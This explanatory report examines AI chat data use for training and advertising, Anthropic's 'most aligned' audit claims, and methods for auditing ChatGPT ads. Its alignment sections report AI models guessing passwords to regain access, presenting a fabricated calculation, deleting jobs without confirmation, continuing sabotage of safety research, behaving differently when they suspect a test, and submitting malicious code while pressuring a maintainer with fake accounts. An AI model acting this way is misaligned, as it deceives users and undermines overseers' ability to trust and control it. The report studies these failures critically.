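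The new terms covered the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not the products Anthropic sells to businesses, governments and schools. Existing users saw a pop-up and had until 8 October to decide, after which they had to make a selection to keep using Claude. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* describes a prominent "Accept" button and, in smaller type, a "Help improve Claude" switch that was already on. Someone who pressed the button without turning off the switch would have agreed to both the new terms and training.

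The change applied only to new chats and to old ones that the user reopened. Anthropic said it would not use deleted conversations in future training, and that users could change the setting at any time. Changing it affects only later training and can't undo what a model has already learned. Wheeler adds that even if users opt out, Anthropic may process conversations that it flags for safety review or that users report through feedback.

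Anthropic was more open about this than it had to be. It emailed users, asked them to choose, and stated the five-year retention period in its announcement. But it also set the default to the option that gave it more data.

### Meta uses AI chats to choose advertisements

Meta announced on 1 October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to personalise the posts and advertisements they see on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. It began notifying users on 7 October, and the change took effect on 16 December. In Meta's example, someone who chats with the assistant about hiking may later see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails, and advertisements for boots.

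Meta said it would not use conversations about subjects including religion, politics, health and sexual orientation to choose advertisements. It initially did not use AI chats for advertising in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Elsewhere, users could adjust their advertising preferences, but they could keep their AI chats out of the advertising system only by not using the assistant.

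King and colleagues discuss a principle called purpose limitation, which means that a company should use data only for the purpose it collected them for. A hiker who asks which trail suits a bad knee gives Meta that information to get an answer. If Meta then uses it to show the hiker an advertisement for boots on Instagram, that is a different purpose, even if the hiker is glad to see the advertisement. It is more serious when someone asks how to stop spending so much on clothes and then sees more clothing advertisements, which can happen because money worries aren't on Meta's list of excluded subjects.

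### "We never sell your data to advertisers"

In its January 2026 principle of "conversation privacy", OpenAI promises to keep conversations with ChatGPT private from advertisers and adds, "we never sell your data to advertisers".

According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for users, advertisers never receive a user's chats, memories, name, email address, precise location or IP address. They get totals, such as how many people saw or clicked an ad. If a user chooses to message an advertiser, the advertiser sees only those messages.

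A company can earn money from data without selling it. OpenAI uses the current conversation to choose an advertisement. If personalisation is on, it can also use past chats, memories and the user's history with advertisements. Turning personalisation off stops the use of past chats but not of the current conversation.

*Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, explains that they can supply "context hints" describing the conversations where their product is relevant. For example, a removal firm could enter "people planning to move house".

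1. A user asks ChatGPT how to tell the children about a move. OpenAI's system matches the conversation to the hint and shows the firm's advertisement. The firm has learned nothing about this person.
2. The user clicks. OpenAI lets advertisers add tracking labels to their links, so the firm can tell that this visitor came from its moving-house campaign. It can infer that the visitor is probably moving, though not with certainty, because the hints only guide the matching.
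3. The user types in a name and address to get a quote. The firm can now attach the probable move to a named person.
4. The user books. The firm can report the sale to OpenAI so that both can measure whether the advertisement worked.

OpenAI hasn't sold anyone's data. The advertiser still learned something from the conversation, but only because the user clicked, and much less than it would have learned by reading the chat.

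The last step also sends data to OpenAI, and a promise not to sell data doesn't limit how much a company collects. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) says the company could receive information from advertisers about people's purchases. As PPC Land points out, the policy doesn't specify which categories of purchase data this includes or how the transfer works.

The matching increases what OpenAI can earn from advertisements. OpenAI suggests that advertisers who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. Suppose a click brings in $4. If one person in 200 clicks on an unmatched advertisement, it earns an average of 2 cents each time it is shown. If matching raises the rate to one in 40, it earns 10 cents. In the earlier example, where an answer cost 2 cents and one answer in four carried an advertisement, longer conversations became profitable when each advertisement shown earned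 more than 8 cents. Matching could therefore give OpenAI a reason to want longer conversations, even though no data leave the company.

The promise also covers only advertisers. To advertise its own products elsewhere, OpenAI shares some user information with what it calls marketing partners, such as social networks and large advertising platforms. Its page about these promotions lists cookie identifiers, IP addresses, scrambled versions of email addresses and phone numbers, and whether someone has signed up for the free plan. It doesn't share conversations or uploaded files. Some US state laws class this as "sharing" for targeted advertising, and users can opt out. According to a WIRED report reposted in Askhoma's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, the setting was on by default for free accounts. So OpenAI can truthfully say that advertisers in ChatGPT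 never receive a user's IP address, while it sends that address to an advertising platform to promote its own products.

dfewer, in *Advertising Will Change AI*, argues on the website of the Canadian internet-law clinic CIPPIC that OpenAI is selling "what that conversation says about us", if not the conversation itself. That overstates what advertisers receive, since they are paying to reach a person and get no description of that person. But it identifies a real limit of the promise. Keeping a chat secret from a removal firm protects the user from being known by the firm. It doesn't protect them from being influenced by an advertisement that OpenAI chose because of what they had confided.

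### The case for using chats

The companies mainly argue that conversations make models better. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* claims gains in accuracy, general ability and safety. Anthropic expects its models to get better at coding, reasoning and detecting scams and abuse, with fewer false alarms about harmless chats. King and colleagues report that Microsoft also says a wider range of conversations helps its models serve regional languages and cultures. These benefits are plausible, because staff who write test questions can't think of everything that hundreds of millions of people will ask, and a system needs examples of fraud to recognise it.

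However, whether more user data makes a model serve users better depends on how the developer uses that data in training. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, for example, used more feedback from users and made the model flatter them.

The companies also argue that users are in control. ChatGPT has temporary chats, which OpenAI doesn't use for training and may keep for up to 30 days for safety. Users can also turn off training without losing their chat history, delete conversations and clear their advertising data. These controls are useful to people who know about them, and OpenAI wouldn't offer so many if it had no interest in what its users want.

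### Does leaving a switch on mean agreeing?

Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 700 never look at the training setting. Of the 300 who do, half allow training. If the setting is on by default, 850 people contribute their chats. If it is off by default, 150 do. In the first case, the company could truthfully report that "85% of our users share their chats to help improve the model," but most of that figure would come from its choice of default.

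King and colleagues expect most people to leave such settings alone, particularly when they have no visible effect on the product. They base this on general research into defaults and didn't measure how many chatbot users opt out. They also object to OpenAI's label, "Improve the model for everyone", because it makes refusing feel selfish. The same setting could be labeled "Use my chats for training".

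Anthropic's pop-up was better than a setting that users have to find, because it made people respond. But the switch was already on, so their responses are ambiguous. Some users will have read the text and agreed, and others will have just pressed the largest button. Anthropic could tell how many were in each group by starting the switch off for a random half of users. If the choice reflected what people wanted, the starting position would make little difference.

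Companies can reasonably argue for training on users' chats by default. One person's chats hardly affect a model, so nobody has much reason to opt in, even if everyone would benefit from a model trained on everyone's chats. Enrolling people by default can solve this problem, as some countries do with organ donation. But the argument also applies to businesses, which would benefit from better models too, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't enrol their business customers by default. Businesses have trade secrets and legal duties that most individuals don't. They also have lawyers who read the terms, and they can take large contracts elsewhere.

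OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) relies on consent for personalised advertisements, so the user has to say yes. For training, it relies on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that lets a company go ahead without asking, as long as people can object. A ChatGPT user in Paris who ignores every setting has therefore not agreed to personalised advertisements, but OpenAI may still train on their chats.

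## What does a company measure when it calls a model its "most aligned"?

A company that calls a model its "most aligned" is making a claim of technical alignment, describing how the trained software behaves in tests. Anthropic's launches provide the clearest examples. Anthropic could start training on every customer's chats tomorrow, and its newest model would still be just as "aligned" in the sense its launch announcements use.

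Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, calls it "our most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". A system card is the report a developer publishes on a model's tests, abilities and risks, and the audit is a large set of simulated conversations that Anthropic designs, runs and scores. Press reports carried different versions of the claim. Axios' *Anthropic releases new model, Opus 5* (2026) quoted Anthropic calling it "the most aligned Opus model", which compares it only with other Opus models. The headline of The Next Web's *Claude Opus 5 matches Fable on coding at half the price* called it the most aligned model Anthropic "has ever shipped", and mentioned the audit only in the line underneath.

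### When Anthropic uses the phrase

Anthropic made its boldest claim of this kind in November 2025, when it called Claude Opus 4.5 "likely the best-aligned frontier model by any developer", as AiNews reported. In the system card, Anthropic described the model more modestly as "broadly well-aligned". Anthropic next used a superlative in April 2026, for Mythos Preview. It called the model its best-aligned release "by a significant margin", according to *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of the model's system card.

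| Date | Model | Anthropic's verdict | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | Opus 4.5 | "likely the best-aligned" | Every developer's leading models | AiNews |
| Feb 2026 | Opus 4.6 | "well-aligned", about level | Opus 4.5 | Anthropic |
| Apr 2026 | Mythos Preview | Best-aligned "by a significant margin" | Anthropic's earlier releases | *Section 4a* |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Misaligned behaviour "low", about level | Opus 4.8 | Anthropic |
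| July 2026 | Opus 5 | "most aligned model to date" | Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 | Anthropic |
| Sept 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | "a slight regression" | Opus 5 | Anthropic |

The table counts in Anthropic's favour. The phrase would mean very little if the company used it for every new model, but half of these models got no superlative, and the company reported that one was a step backwards. *Claude Opus 5.5*, the product page for another September model, doesn't use the phrase and refers readers to the system card. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the November launch page, opens with coding, reasoning and vision. Still, the regressions are in long technical reports and the superlatives are in headlines, so a casual reader will mostly see the superlatives.

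The July claim also leaves open whether Opus 5 beat Mythos Preview on the audit. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic placed that model slightly behind Mythos Preview. It then named three models that Opus 5 had beaten, and Mythos Preview was not one of them. Opus 5 may well have beaten it too, but other tests in the same card gave mixed results. In one, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, had each model take over a research session in which it appeared to have already begun sabotaging safety work. Opus 5 continued the sabotage in 0.1% of trials and Mythos Preview in 1.7%. On a test of honesty under pressure, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos Preview.

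"Most aligned" also doesn't mean "safest". Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview, its best-aligned model at the time, probably posed "the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. Both can be true if people trust a better-aligned model with bigger jobs, where each failure does more damage. Suppose an older model goes wrong in ten of every million tasks and does $1,000 of damage each time, for a total of $10,000. Its successor goes wrong in only two, but does $20,000 of damage each time, for a total of $40,000.

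### How the audit works

Anthropic runs about 3,200 sessions for each model. In outline:

1. Anthropic draws on a list of about 1,600 scenarios, largely handwritten, and uses each one twice. In some, a user wants help with fraud or a weapon. Others give the model a chance to do something harmful that nobody asked for, and others are routine.
2. Another model, the investigator, acts out the scenario. It plays the user, writes the standing instructions, makes up the results of any tools and can rewind the conversation to try something else. In some sessions the model under test works with real tools on an isolated computer.
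3. A judge model reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen traits, on a scale that goes up to 10. They include deceiving the user, sycophancy, encouraging delusions and cooperating with misuse.
4. Anthropic averages the scores for each trait across all the sessions.

The headline figure is the average score for "misaligned behavior", a broad trait that the judge scores separately. It covers both helping with misuse and harmful actions the model takes on its own initiative. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* gives Opus 5's score as 2.3, where lower is better.

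It is hard to say whether 2.3 is good, because the judge scores every transcript on every trait that could possibly apply. A conversation about someone's pension also gets a score for political propaganda. Suppose 80 of the 3,200 sessions involve a user who is losing touch with reality, and the model encourages nearly all of them and scores 9 each time. In the other 3,120 sessions the subject never comes up, and the model scores 1. The model's average for encouraging delusions is (80 × 9 + 3,120 × 1) / 3,200 = 1.2, which looks excellent.

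Anthropic acknowledges that the scores' absolute values are often hard to interpret and recommends using them mainly to compare models. Those comparisons work only within a single audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, from the same online summary of the April card, gives Mythos Preview a score of about 1.4 for misaligned behaviour. Opus 5 got a much worse score of 2.3 in the July audit, but that audit used about 450 more scenarios than April's roughly 1,150. The July set included 163 that began from real sessions offering an especially good opportunity to undermine Anthropic and its safety work. Anthropic is right to keep making the test harder, but this leaves customers without a fixed scale for comparing models from one year to the next.

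Anthropic's own models also serve as the investigator, the judge and the model being tested. Mythos 5 was the judge in July, and one of the investigators was a version of Opus 4.8 without the usual safety training. Mythos 5 scored Opus 5 as better aligned than itself on most traits, which is some evidence that the judge doesn't favour itself. Shared blind spots are harder to rule out. If Claude models generally treat some kind of flattery as good manners, the investigator won't probe for it and the judge won't mark it down. Human reviewers might catch it, as some of OpenAI's testers partly did with GPT-4o, but Anthropic's staff read only hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts.

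### Choosing what counts

A model's average score depends on the mix of scenarios tested. Suppose lower scores are better, and Model A is very good at refusing criminals but mediocre with ordinary users, scoring 1 in misuse scenarios and 3 in everyday ones. Model B scores 2 and 1.5. If three-quarters of the scenarios are about misuse, A averages 1.5 and B about 1.9, so A is the company's "most aligned" model. If only a quarter are, A averages 2.5 and B about 1.6, so B is. The ranking flips when misuse makes up 60% of the scenarios. A customer who wanted honest advice about a pension would be better off with B in either case.

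Anthropic has to choose some mix, and there is no neutral one. Its own results for Opus 5 show why the choice matters to customers. The model cooperated with misuse less than any other Anthropic tested, which mainly protects other people from its users. For the users themselves, the results were more mixed:

- It was much better at disclosing its own bad or lazy work, and less likely to deceive them or leave out something important.
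- It was slightly more condescending than the models Anthropic compared it with.
- It ignored explicit limits on what it was allowed to do about as often as Opus 4.8, and slightly more often than Mythos 5.
- In a separate test of factual knowledge, its accuracy was 11% higher than Opus 4.8's, but its rate of made-up answers was also 6% higher, because it was less willing to admit that it didn't know.

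Some of the traits come close to user alignment, such as whether the model's actions support its users' flourishing and whether it shows "self-serving bias", which includes favouring Anthropic without being asked to. A model that talked people into keeping a $20 plan they didn't need could lose points on both. But Anthropic tested the model under various instructions and mostly outside the Claude app, so the score doesn't cover what the app's designers add. It also doesn't cover the price of the plan, what happens to the conversation afterwards, or whether the company carries advertising.

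Customers don't always get the advertised model, either. When Opus 5's safeguards detect certain risky requests, they can pass the conversation to Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this made the whole system score slightly worse on some traits, because Opus 4.8 is less aligned. It still believes the combination is safer, since Opus 4.8 is less capable of helping someone do serious harm. Accepting a lower alignment score for the sake of safety seems sensible, and it is another reason not to treat alignment and safety as the same thing.

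### The bad results

Anthropic publishes many details about Opus 5 that an advertiser would leave out. During one test, an early version was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Another time, the model worked out that the answer to a multiple-choice question was 3,300, saw that this wasn't an option, and chose 3,600, which it presented as the result of a calculation. In a simulated session, it was told to get confirmation before deleting anything, but it treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as confirmation and deleted 120 jobs.

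Anthropic monitored the model's use inside the company and found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the answers it checked. Even at that rate, a service that produced ten million answers a day could have hundreds of such cases daily. In nearly all the examples, the model was trying to finish the job someone had given it, so a customer might be pleased with the result until the workaround caused harm.

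Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to many of its internal discussions and asked it whether the draft alignment section was fair. The model replied that the section was honest and often self-critical, but that it understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. The company revised the draft and printed the criticism. Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own product, so the review was hardly independent, but a company that only wanted a good headline wouldn't have asked for the review or printed the criticism.

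Anthropic has continued to report bad results since. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, when working as an agent without the usual extra safeguards, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models evaluated.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI publishes figures on how closely its models follow its *Model Spec*. Anthropic's audit includes a score for violating Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. Each company is therefore grading its models partly against its own rules, and the rules differ, so a model could rank as the most aligned by one company's standard and score poorly by the other's. Fred, the bot that hides which model it runs on, passes OpenAI's test but would probably lose points on Anthropic's, which measures whether a model goes along with instructions to deceive a user.

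Google has published less. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Mowshowitz contrasted Anthropic's 150 pages on that model with Google's brief overview of its tests for Gemini 3 Pro, which often mentioned a test without giving the result. He complained that Anthropic also omitted results in several places, but he agreed that Opus 4.5 was the most aligned leading model so far. That was an experienced reader's judgement, but unequal disclosure complicates any such ranking, because a company that reveals less gives critics less to find. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares all three companies' system cards for transparency and for how far outsiders can verify them, but does not evaluate the models themselves.

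Direct comparisons are possible. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview has a section comparing it with other companies' models using Petri, an auditing tool Anthropic has released publicly. The alignment chapter for Opus 5 has no such section. The Opus 5 card does compare rivals on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an assistant reads. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% of the time against the most robust rival. This protection is useful to customers, but the test measures security against third parties, and a model could resist every hidden instruction and still flatter its user.

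### Do cleverer models simply score better?

An older criticism was that many alignment tests mostly measured ability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues reduced many models' results on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning to a single capability score for each model, then checked how closely the models' scores on safety tests correlated with it. Scores on several alignment tests correlated closely with capability, so a company could build a more capable model, see its alignment score rise as a result, and present the increase as progress on safety.

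Ren and other researchers responded in 2025 with a test called MASK, which separates lying from being wrong. Testers first find out what a model believes, then pressure it and check whether it contradicts that belief. A model that sincerely gives the wrong capital of Australia, for example, hasn't lied. This is the honesty test on which Opus 5 did slightly worse than Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview but better than every other model Anthropic compared it with.

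Anthropic's audit doesn't seem to have the fault Ren and colleagues found, at least among its recent models. Anthropic considered Fable 5 (the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with stronger safeguards) more capable overall than Opus 5, but Opus 5 had better alignment scores. Mythos 5.1 came later and scored slightly worse on alignment. In July, "most aligned" clearly didn't just mean "most capable", though a handful of models from one company is too few to show whether alignment and capability scores are related across the industry.

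### Can the model tell that it is in a test?

A good score means much less if the model behaves well only in tests. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. To measure it, the UK AI Security Institute gave models pairs of transcripts, one from real use and the other an imitation, and asked which was real. A model that guessed would be right half the time. The institute's earlier figure for Opus 4.8 was 79%. With better prompts, Opus 4.8 reached 86% and Opus 5 reached 95%.

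Anthropic replied that this ability had not changed how Opus 4.8 behaved. That is possible. A model may recognise a test and behave no differently, or it may think about whether it is in a test only when asked to. In the institute's main test of whether models would sabotage safety research, Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test only 9.8% of the time. But the institute warned that models may recognise a test and act on this without writing it down, so it couldn't be confident that good results would carry over to real use.

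Anthropic's more recent measurements make its reply harder to defend for newer models. Tools translate a model's internal activity into words, and a judge model then scores each audit transcript out of 10. A score of 6 or more means that the signs of awareness are connected to a specific choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 32% of transcripts scored at least 6 for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

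As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. The effect could matter a great deal. Suppose a model averages 2.0 for misaligned behaviour overall, with an average of 1.2 in the 43% of sessions where it suspects a test and 2.6 in the rest. If it never suspected a test in ordinary use, 2.6 would be the better forecast of its behaviour there. A second model that scored 2.2 whether or not it suspected a test would do worse on the audit but better with customers. Awareness could also make a model's score worse, if the model behaves more recklessly because it assumes nothing in the scenario is real.

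How often a model writes that it suspects a test is a poor guide to how often it suspects one. Opus 5 mentioned such suspicions less often in the audit than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, and Anthropic didn't know why. Yet Opus 5 was the best of the models the institute tested at telling real transcripts from imitations. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing so. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

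### The July incident with Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour was low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. A month later, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute described the events in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and says that no harm resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

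The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary customer would not have been using the same system. This is a good defence of Anthropic's product but a weaker one of the alignment score, because the safeguards are separate software around the model, and Anthropic's main audit results also describe the model without them. Switching them off shows what the model does when nothing else stops it, and a claim about the model's own alignment ought to cover that behaviour.

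Mythos 5 may have taken the scenario for an exercise. To check, the institute replayed it and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The attack rate did not fall. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. It may not have believed what the institute told it about the target. But if it did, it could give the right answer about the attack and still carry it out, and a test of its stated opinions alone would have missed the problem.

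The audit gave little warning, since it rated Mythos 5 level with Opus 4.8. But when the institute tested how the models behaved after taking over a session of sabotage, Mythos 5 actively continued in 13.6% of trials, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.8. Its reasoning didn't match its output in 15.6% of trials, compared with 5.4% for Opus 4.8. Sabotaging research is different from attacking a stranger's software, and this result wouldn't have predicted the incident in any detail. It does show that two models with similar average scores can behave very differently once something has started to go wrong.

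In July, Anthropic assessed the overall risk from misalignment as "very low". By September, after disclosing incidents in cybersecurity tests, it had raised this to "low". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with "low" for the November model. He also lists a test of whether that model will publish harmful material to public code-sharing sites, which is close to what Mythos 5 did in July.

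Newer Claude models attacked less often when the institute ran them through the July scenario. Their responses also more often included statements that they were being tested, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement would remain in a situation they treated as real.

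## What evidence would let outsiders check these claims?

Outsiders can check a claim only if they know what result would prove it wrong. AI companies rarely name such a result, but each of the main claims implies one.

| Claim | What it predicts | Data needed | Who holds the data | Can outsiders get them now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" | OpenAI rejects changes that lengthen sessions without helping users | Launch criteria, results of product experiments, training rewards | OpenAI | No |
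| "Ads do not influence the answers", while ChatGPT is answering | The same question gets the same mix of answers with and without an advertisement | Thousands of paired answers; system design; logs of the text the model received | Anyone can collect answers; OpenAI has the rest | Answers yes, logs no |
| The same promise, during training | Training doesn't reward answers or conversations for suiting advertisers | Training rewards and the data behind them | OpenAI | No |
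| "Our goals are aligned with yours" | Customers who benefit stay, and those who don't leave | Users' later outcomes and regrets, matched to renewals | Users know the outcomes; OpenAI has the billing records | Partly, by following volunteers |
| "Our most aligned model to date" | The model still comes first when other people write, run and score the tests | The models, the scenarios and the scoring rules | Anthropic | Partly, by testing released models |

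The promise about advertising has two rows because advertising could affect an answer in two ways. ChatGPT might read an advertisement while writing its answer, or OpenAI might already have trained it to favour conversations that suit advertisers. Comparing answers with and without an advertisement can detect only the first effect, because the same trained model writes both answers.

### When time spent and helpfulness conflict

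OpenAI could measure time spent without optimising for it, so the test is what it does when time spent and helpfulness conflict. Suppose it runs 200 product experiments in a year. In 170 of them, time spent and users' success at their tasks rise or fall together, so the launch decisions don't show which one OpenAI was pursuing. In the other 30, the new version keeps people using the product longer but helps them less. If OpenAI launches two of those 30, its promise not to optimise for time spent looks sound, but if it launches 20, the promise is false.

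An auditor would need the launch criteria set before each experiment, because a company can usually justify a launch afterwards. They would also need to know what the training process rewards. A model trained on thumbs-up ratings could learn habits that keep people talking, even if its reward doesn't count time spent.

Outsiders can't settle the matter by observing ChatGPT's behaviour. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) found that ChatGPT asked the user a question in 82% of the answers where it recommended a product, compared with 94% for Google's Gemini and 97% for the AI summaries in Google Search. A question such as "What's your budget?" lengthens the conversation, but it often improves the advice too. The records that would show why a company encouraged such questions stay inside the company unless employees talk to journalists or a court orders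 their release.

### What counting advertisements has shown

Outsiders know much more about ChatGPT's advertisements, because anyone with a free account can see them. The study that Friedler and colleagues discussed for the Brookings Institution in October 2026 seems to be *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which they published with Ro Encarnación in August. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers created 91 simulated accounts, or sock puppets, to represent people from neighbourhoods with different incomes and racial make-up. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements, or about one for every 35 conversations.

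Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more advertisements. The odds of seeing one were 2% lower for every extra $1,000 of median household income, which compounds to about 64% lower over $50,000. An account with a 4% chance of seeing an advertisement would have a chance of about 1.5% if its neighbourhood's median household income were $50,000 higher. The researchers couldn't say why, but advertisers' targeting or differences in what the simulated people talked about might explain it. They found no significant link with race, but their sample was too small to rule one out. They also found that the advertisements were clearly separate from the answers, which supports that part of OpenAI's promise.

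SE Ranking, which sells software for tracking how brands appear in search results and AI answers, counted advertisements in ChatGPT on a single day, 23 July 2026. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that the company entered 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States and saw an advertisement with 12,974 of the answers, or 25.94%.

A count like this can test promises about where advertisements appear, such as OpenAI's February rule against showing them near health or politics. SE Ranking found advertisements on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts and 28.76% of its news and politics prompts. These figures don't prove that OpenAI broke its rule, because many of the news prompts were about newspaper subscriptions, and SE Ranking may define healthcare more broadly than OpenAI does. The rule may also have changed before the count. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance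 Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that the advertising rules had changed four times since March. Outsiders checking such a promise need the version of the rule in force on the day of the count.

Neither study can show whether advertisements influence answers. SE Ranking found that the answer mentioned the advertiser's brand in 4.44% of cases and cited its website in 3.63%, and Deda concludes that paying rarely gets a company into the answer. But nobody knows how often ChatGPT would have mentioned the same brands without their advertisements. If the rate would have been 2%, advertising more than doubled it, but if it would have been 7%, advertising lowered it. About one advertisement in seven was also no more relevant to the prompt than a randomly chosen one, which keeps the rate low whether or not answers are independent of the advertisements. And an answer could help an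 advertiser without naming it, for example by leaving out a rival or failing to mention that the user doesn't need to buy anything.

SE Ranking came closer to a real comparison in a study of Google's AI Mode, which answers search queries in a similar way. According to KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), SE Ranking compared advertisers with other websites of similar standing and found that Google cited the advertisers no more often. This is mildly reassuring about Google, but websites can differ in ways the researchers didn't match, and citing a shop's website is different from recommending the shop.

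Other counts differ widely. *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026) found ads on about 13% of more than 400,000 answers, half SE Ranking's rate. *Our Early View of ChatGPT Ads* (Seer Interactive, 2026) reports that the share in Seer's data rose significantly within about two weeks. These figures could all be right, because the prompts, accounts and dates were different.

### How many answers a paired test needs

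A paired test is an audit that asks the same question under two conditions, here with and without a brand's advertisement, and compares the answers. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a brand in 35% of answers when the brand isn't advertising. How many answers would an auditor need to detect a rise to 37%?

Two conventions settle the number. The 5% level means that if advertising has no effect, the test will wrongly report one only 5% of the time. Power of 80% means that if the 2-point rise is real, the test has an 80% chance of detecting it. The usual formula for the number of answers in each condition is

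n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. With 0.35 and 0.37, this gives 7.84 × 0.4606 / 0.0004, or about 9,000 answers per condition and 18,000 in all.

Large effects are much easier to find. The drug advertisements in the Mount Sinai study raised the rate from 35% to 47.6%, a change that about 240 answers per condition would be enough to detect. Detecting a 1-point rise would take about 36,000 per condition, since halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of answers needed. A 2-point rise would mean that for every million people who asked the question, 20,000 more would see the brand recommended. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite research that found about 2% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025 were about product and service recommendations.

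Even if the two conditions came out exactly equal, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points either way, so the auditors could rule out a larger average effect but not a smaller one. A small average effect can also include a large effect in one category. If advertising raised recommendations by 20 points for mattresses and did nothing in nine other categories of the same size, the overall rise would be 2 points.

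### Finding answers without an advertisement

Subscribers to the more expensive plans, such as Plus and Pro, see no advertisements, but they may also get a different model, so any difference between their answers and those free users get might not come from advertising. A better comparison is between free users who see advertisements and free users who turn them off in exchange for fewer daily messages, as long as OpenAI gives both groups the same model. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that Google includes advertisements in AI Overviews by default for all users, so outsiders can't make the same comparison there.

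The same question sometimes brings up an advertisement and sometimes doesn't, but comparing the two sets of answers could mislead auditors because an answer can also influence which advertisement appears. Osmundson reports that the model in OpenAI's advertising system interprets what the user wants over several turns of conversation. If ChatGPT has already praised Booking.com, a Booking.com advertisement might be more likely to appear. Auditors would then find more praise for Booking.com alongside its advertisements, even though the praise came first.

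The auditors could avoid this problem by buying the advertisements themselves. SE Ranking has run 48 advertisements in ChatGPT for its own products, though only to see how well they sold. An auditor could work with a hotel chain and toss a coin each morning for 60 days to decide whether its campaign runs that day. Asking 300 hotel questions a day would produce about 9,000 answers with the campaign running and about 9,000 without it, and any change OpenAI made to the model would be unlikely to favour either set.

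This test has weaknesses too. The advertisement won't appear beside every answer, and if it appears beside half of them, a 2-point effect shrinks to 1 point and the auditors need 36,000 answers per condition. A small hotel chain is also an imperfect stand-in for an advertiser that spends millions.

A cheaper test could check whether advertisements reach the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. The auditor puts a made-up word, say "Velorine", in the text of an advertisement and nowhere else on the internet. If ChatGPT uses the word when nobody has mentioned it, the model must have received the advertisement. The word's absence would prove little, since an advertisement can influence an answer without being quoted.

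### Personalisation, updates and graders

Two people can get different answers to the same question because ChatGPT knows different things about them, and their advertisements may differ as well. An auditor who uses 90 accounts in each condition and asks 100 questions from each therefore doesn't have 9,000 independent answers. The number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of answers per account and ρ is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between accounts. If ρ is only 0.02, the factor is 2.98, and the auditor needs about 27,000 answers per condition.

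Auditors can remove most personalisation by not logging in. The Keyword, a news site, reports that advertisements for logged-out users depend entirely on what they have just asked. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes similar advertisements on the Free and Go plans that ignore past chats and memories. Tests done this way would reveal little about long-standing users about whose habits ChatGPT has a lot of information, who may be the people it could influence most.

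Auditors also need to collect answers from the product consumers use. Many researchers prefer a company's API, the connection it sells to software developers, because they can choose the model and automate thousands of requests. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested whether the API is a good substitute by putting 117 real product questions to ChatGPT's website three times each, sending the same question to the API a fraction of a second later each time. On average, the two versions had only 12.0% of their cited websites in common. For comparison, two answers that each cite three sites and share one have an overlap of 20%, because they cite five different sites in total. The website didn't disclose which model it used, so the difference may come from the model or from the search system.

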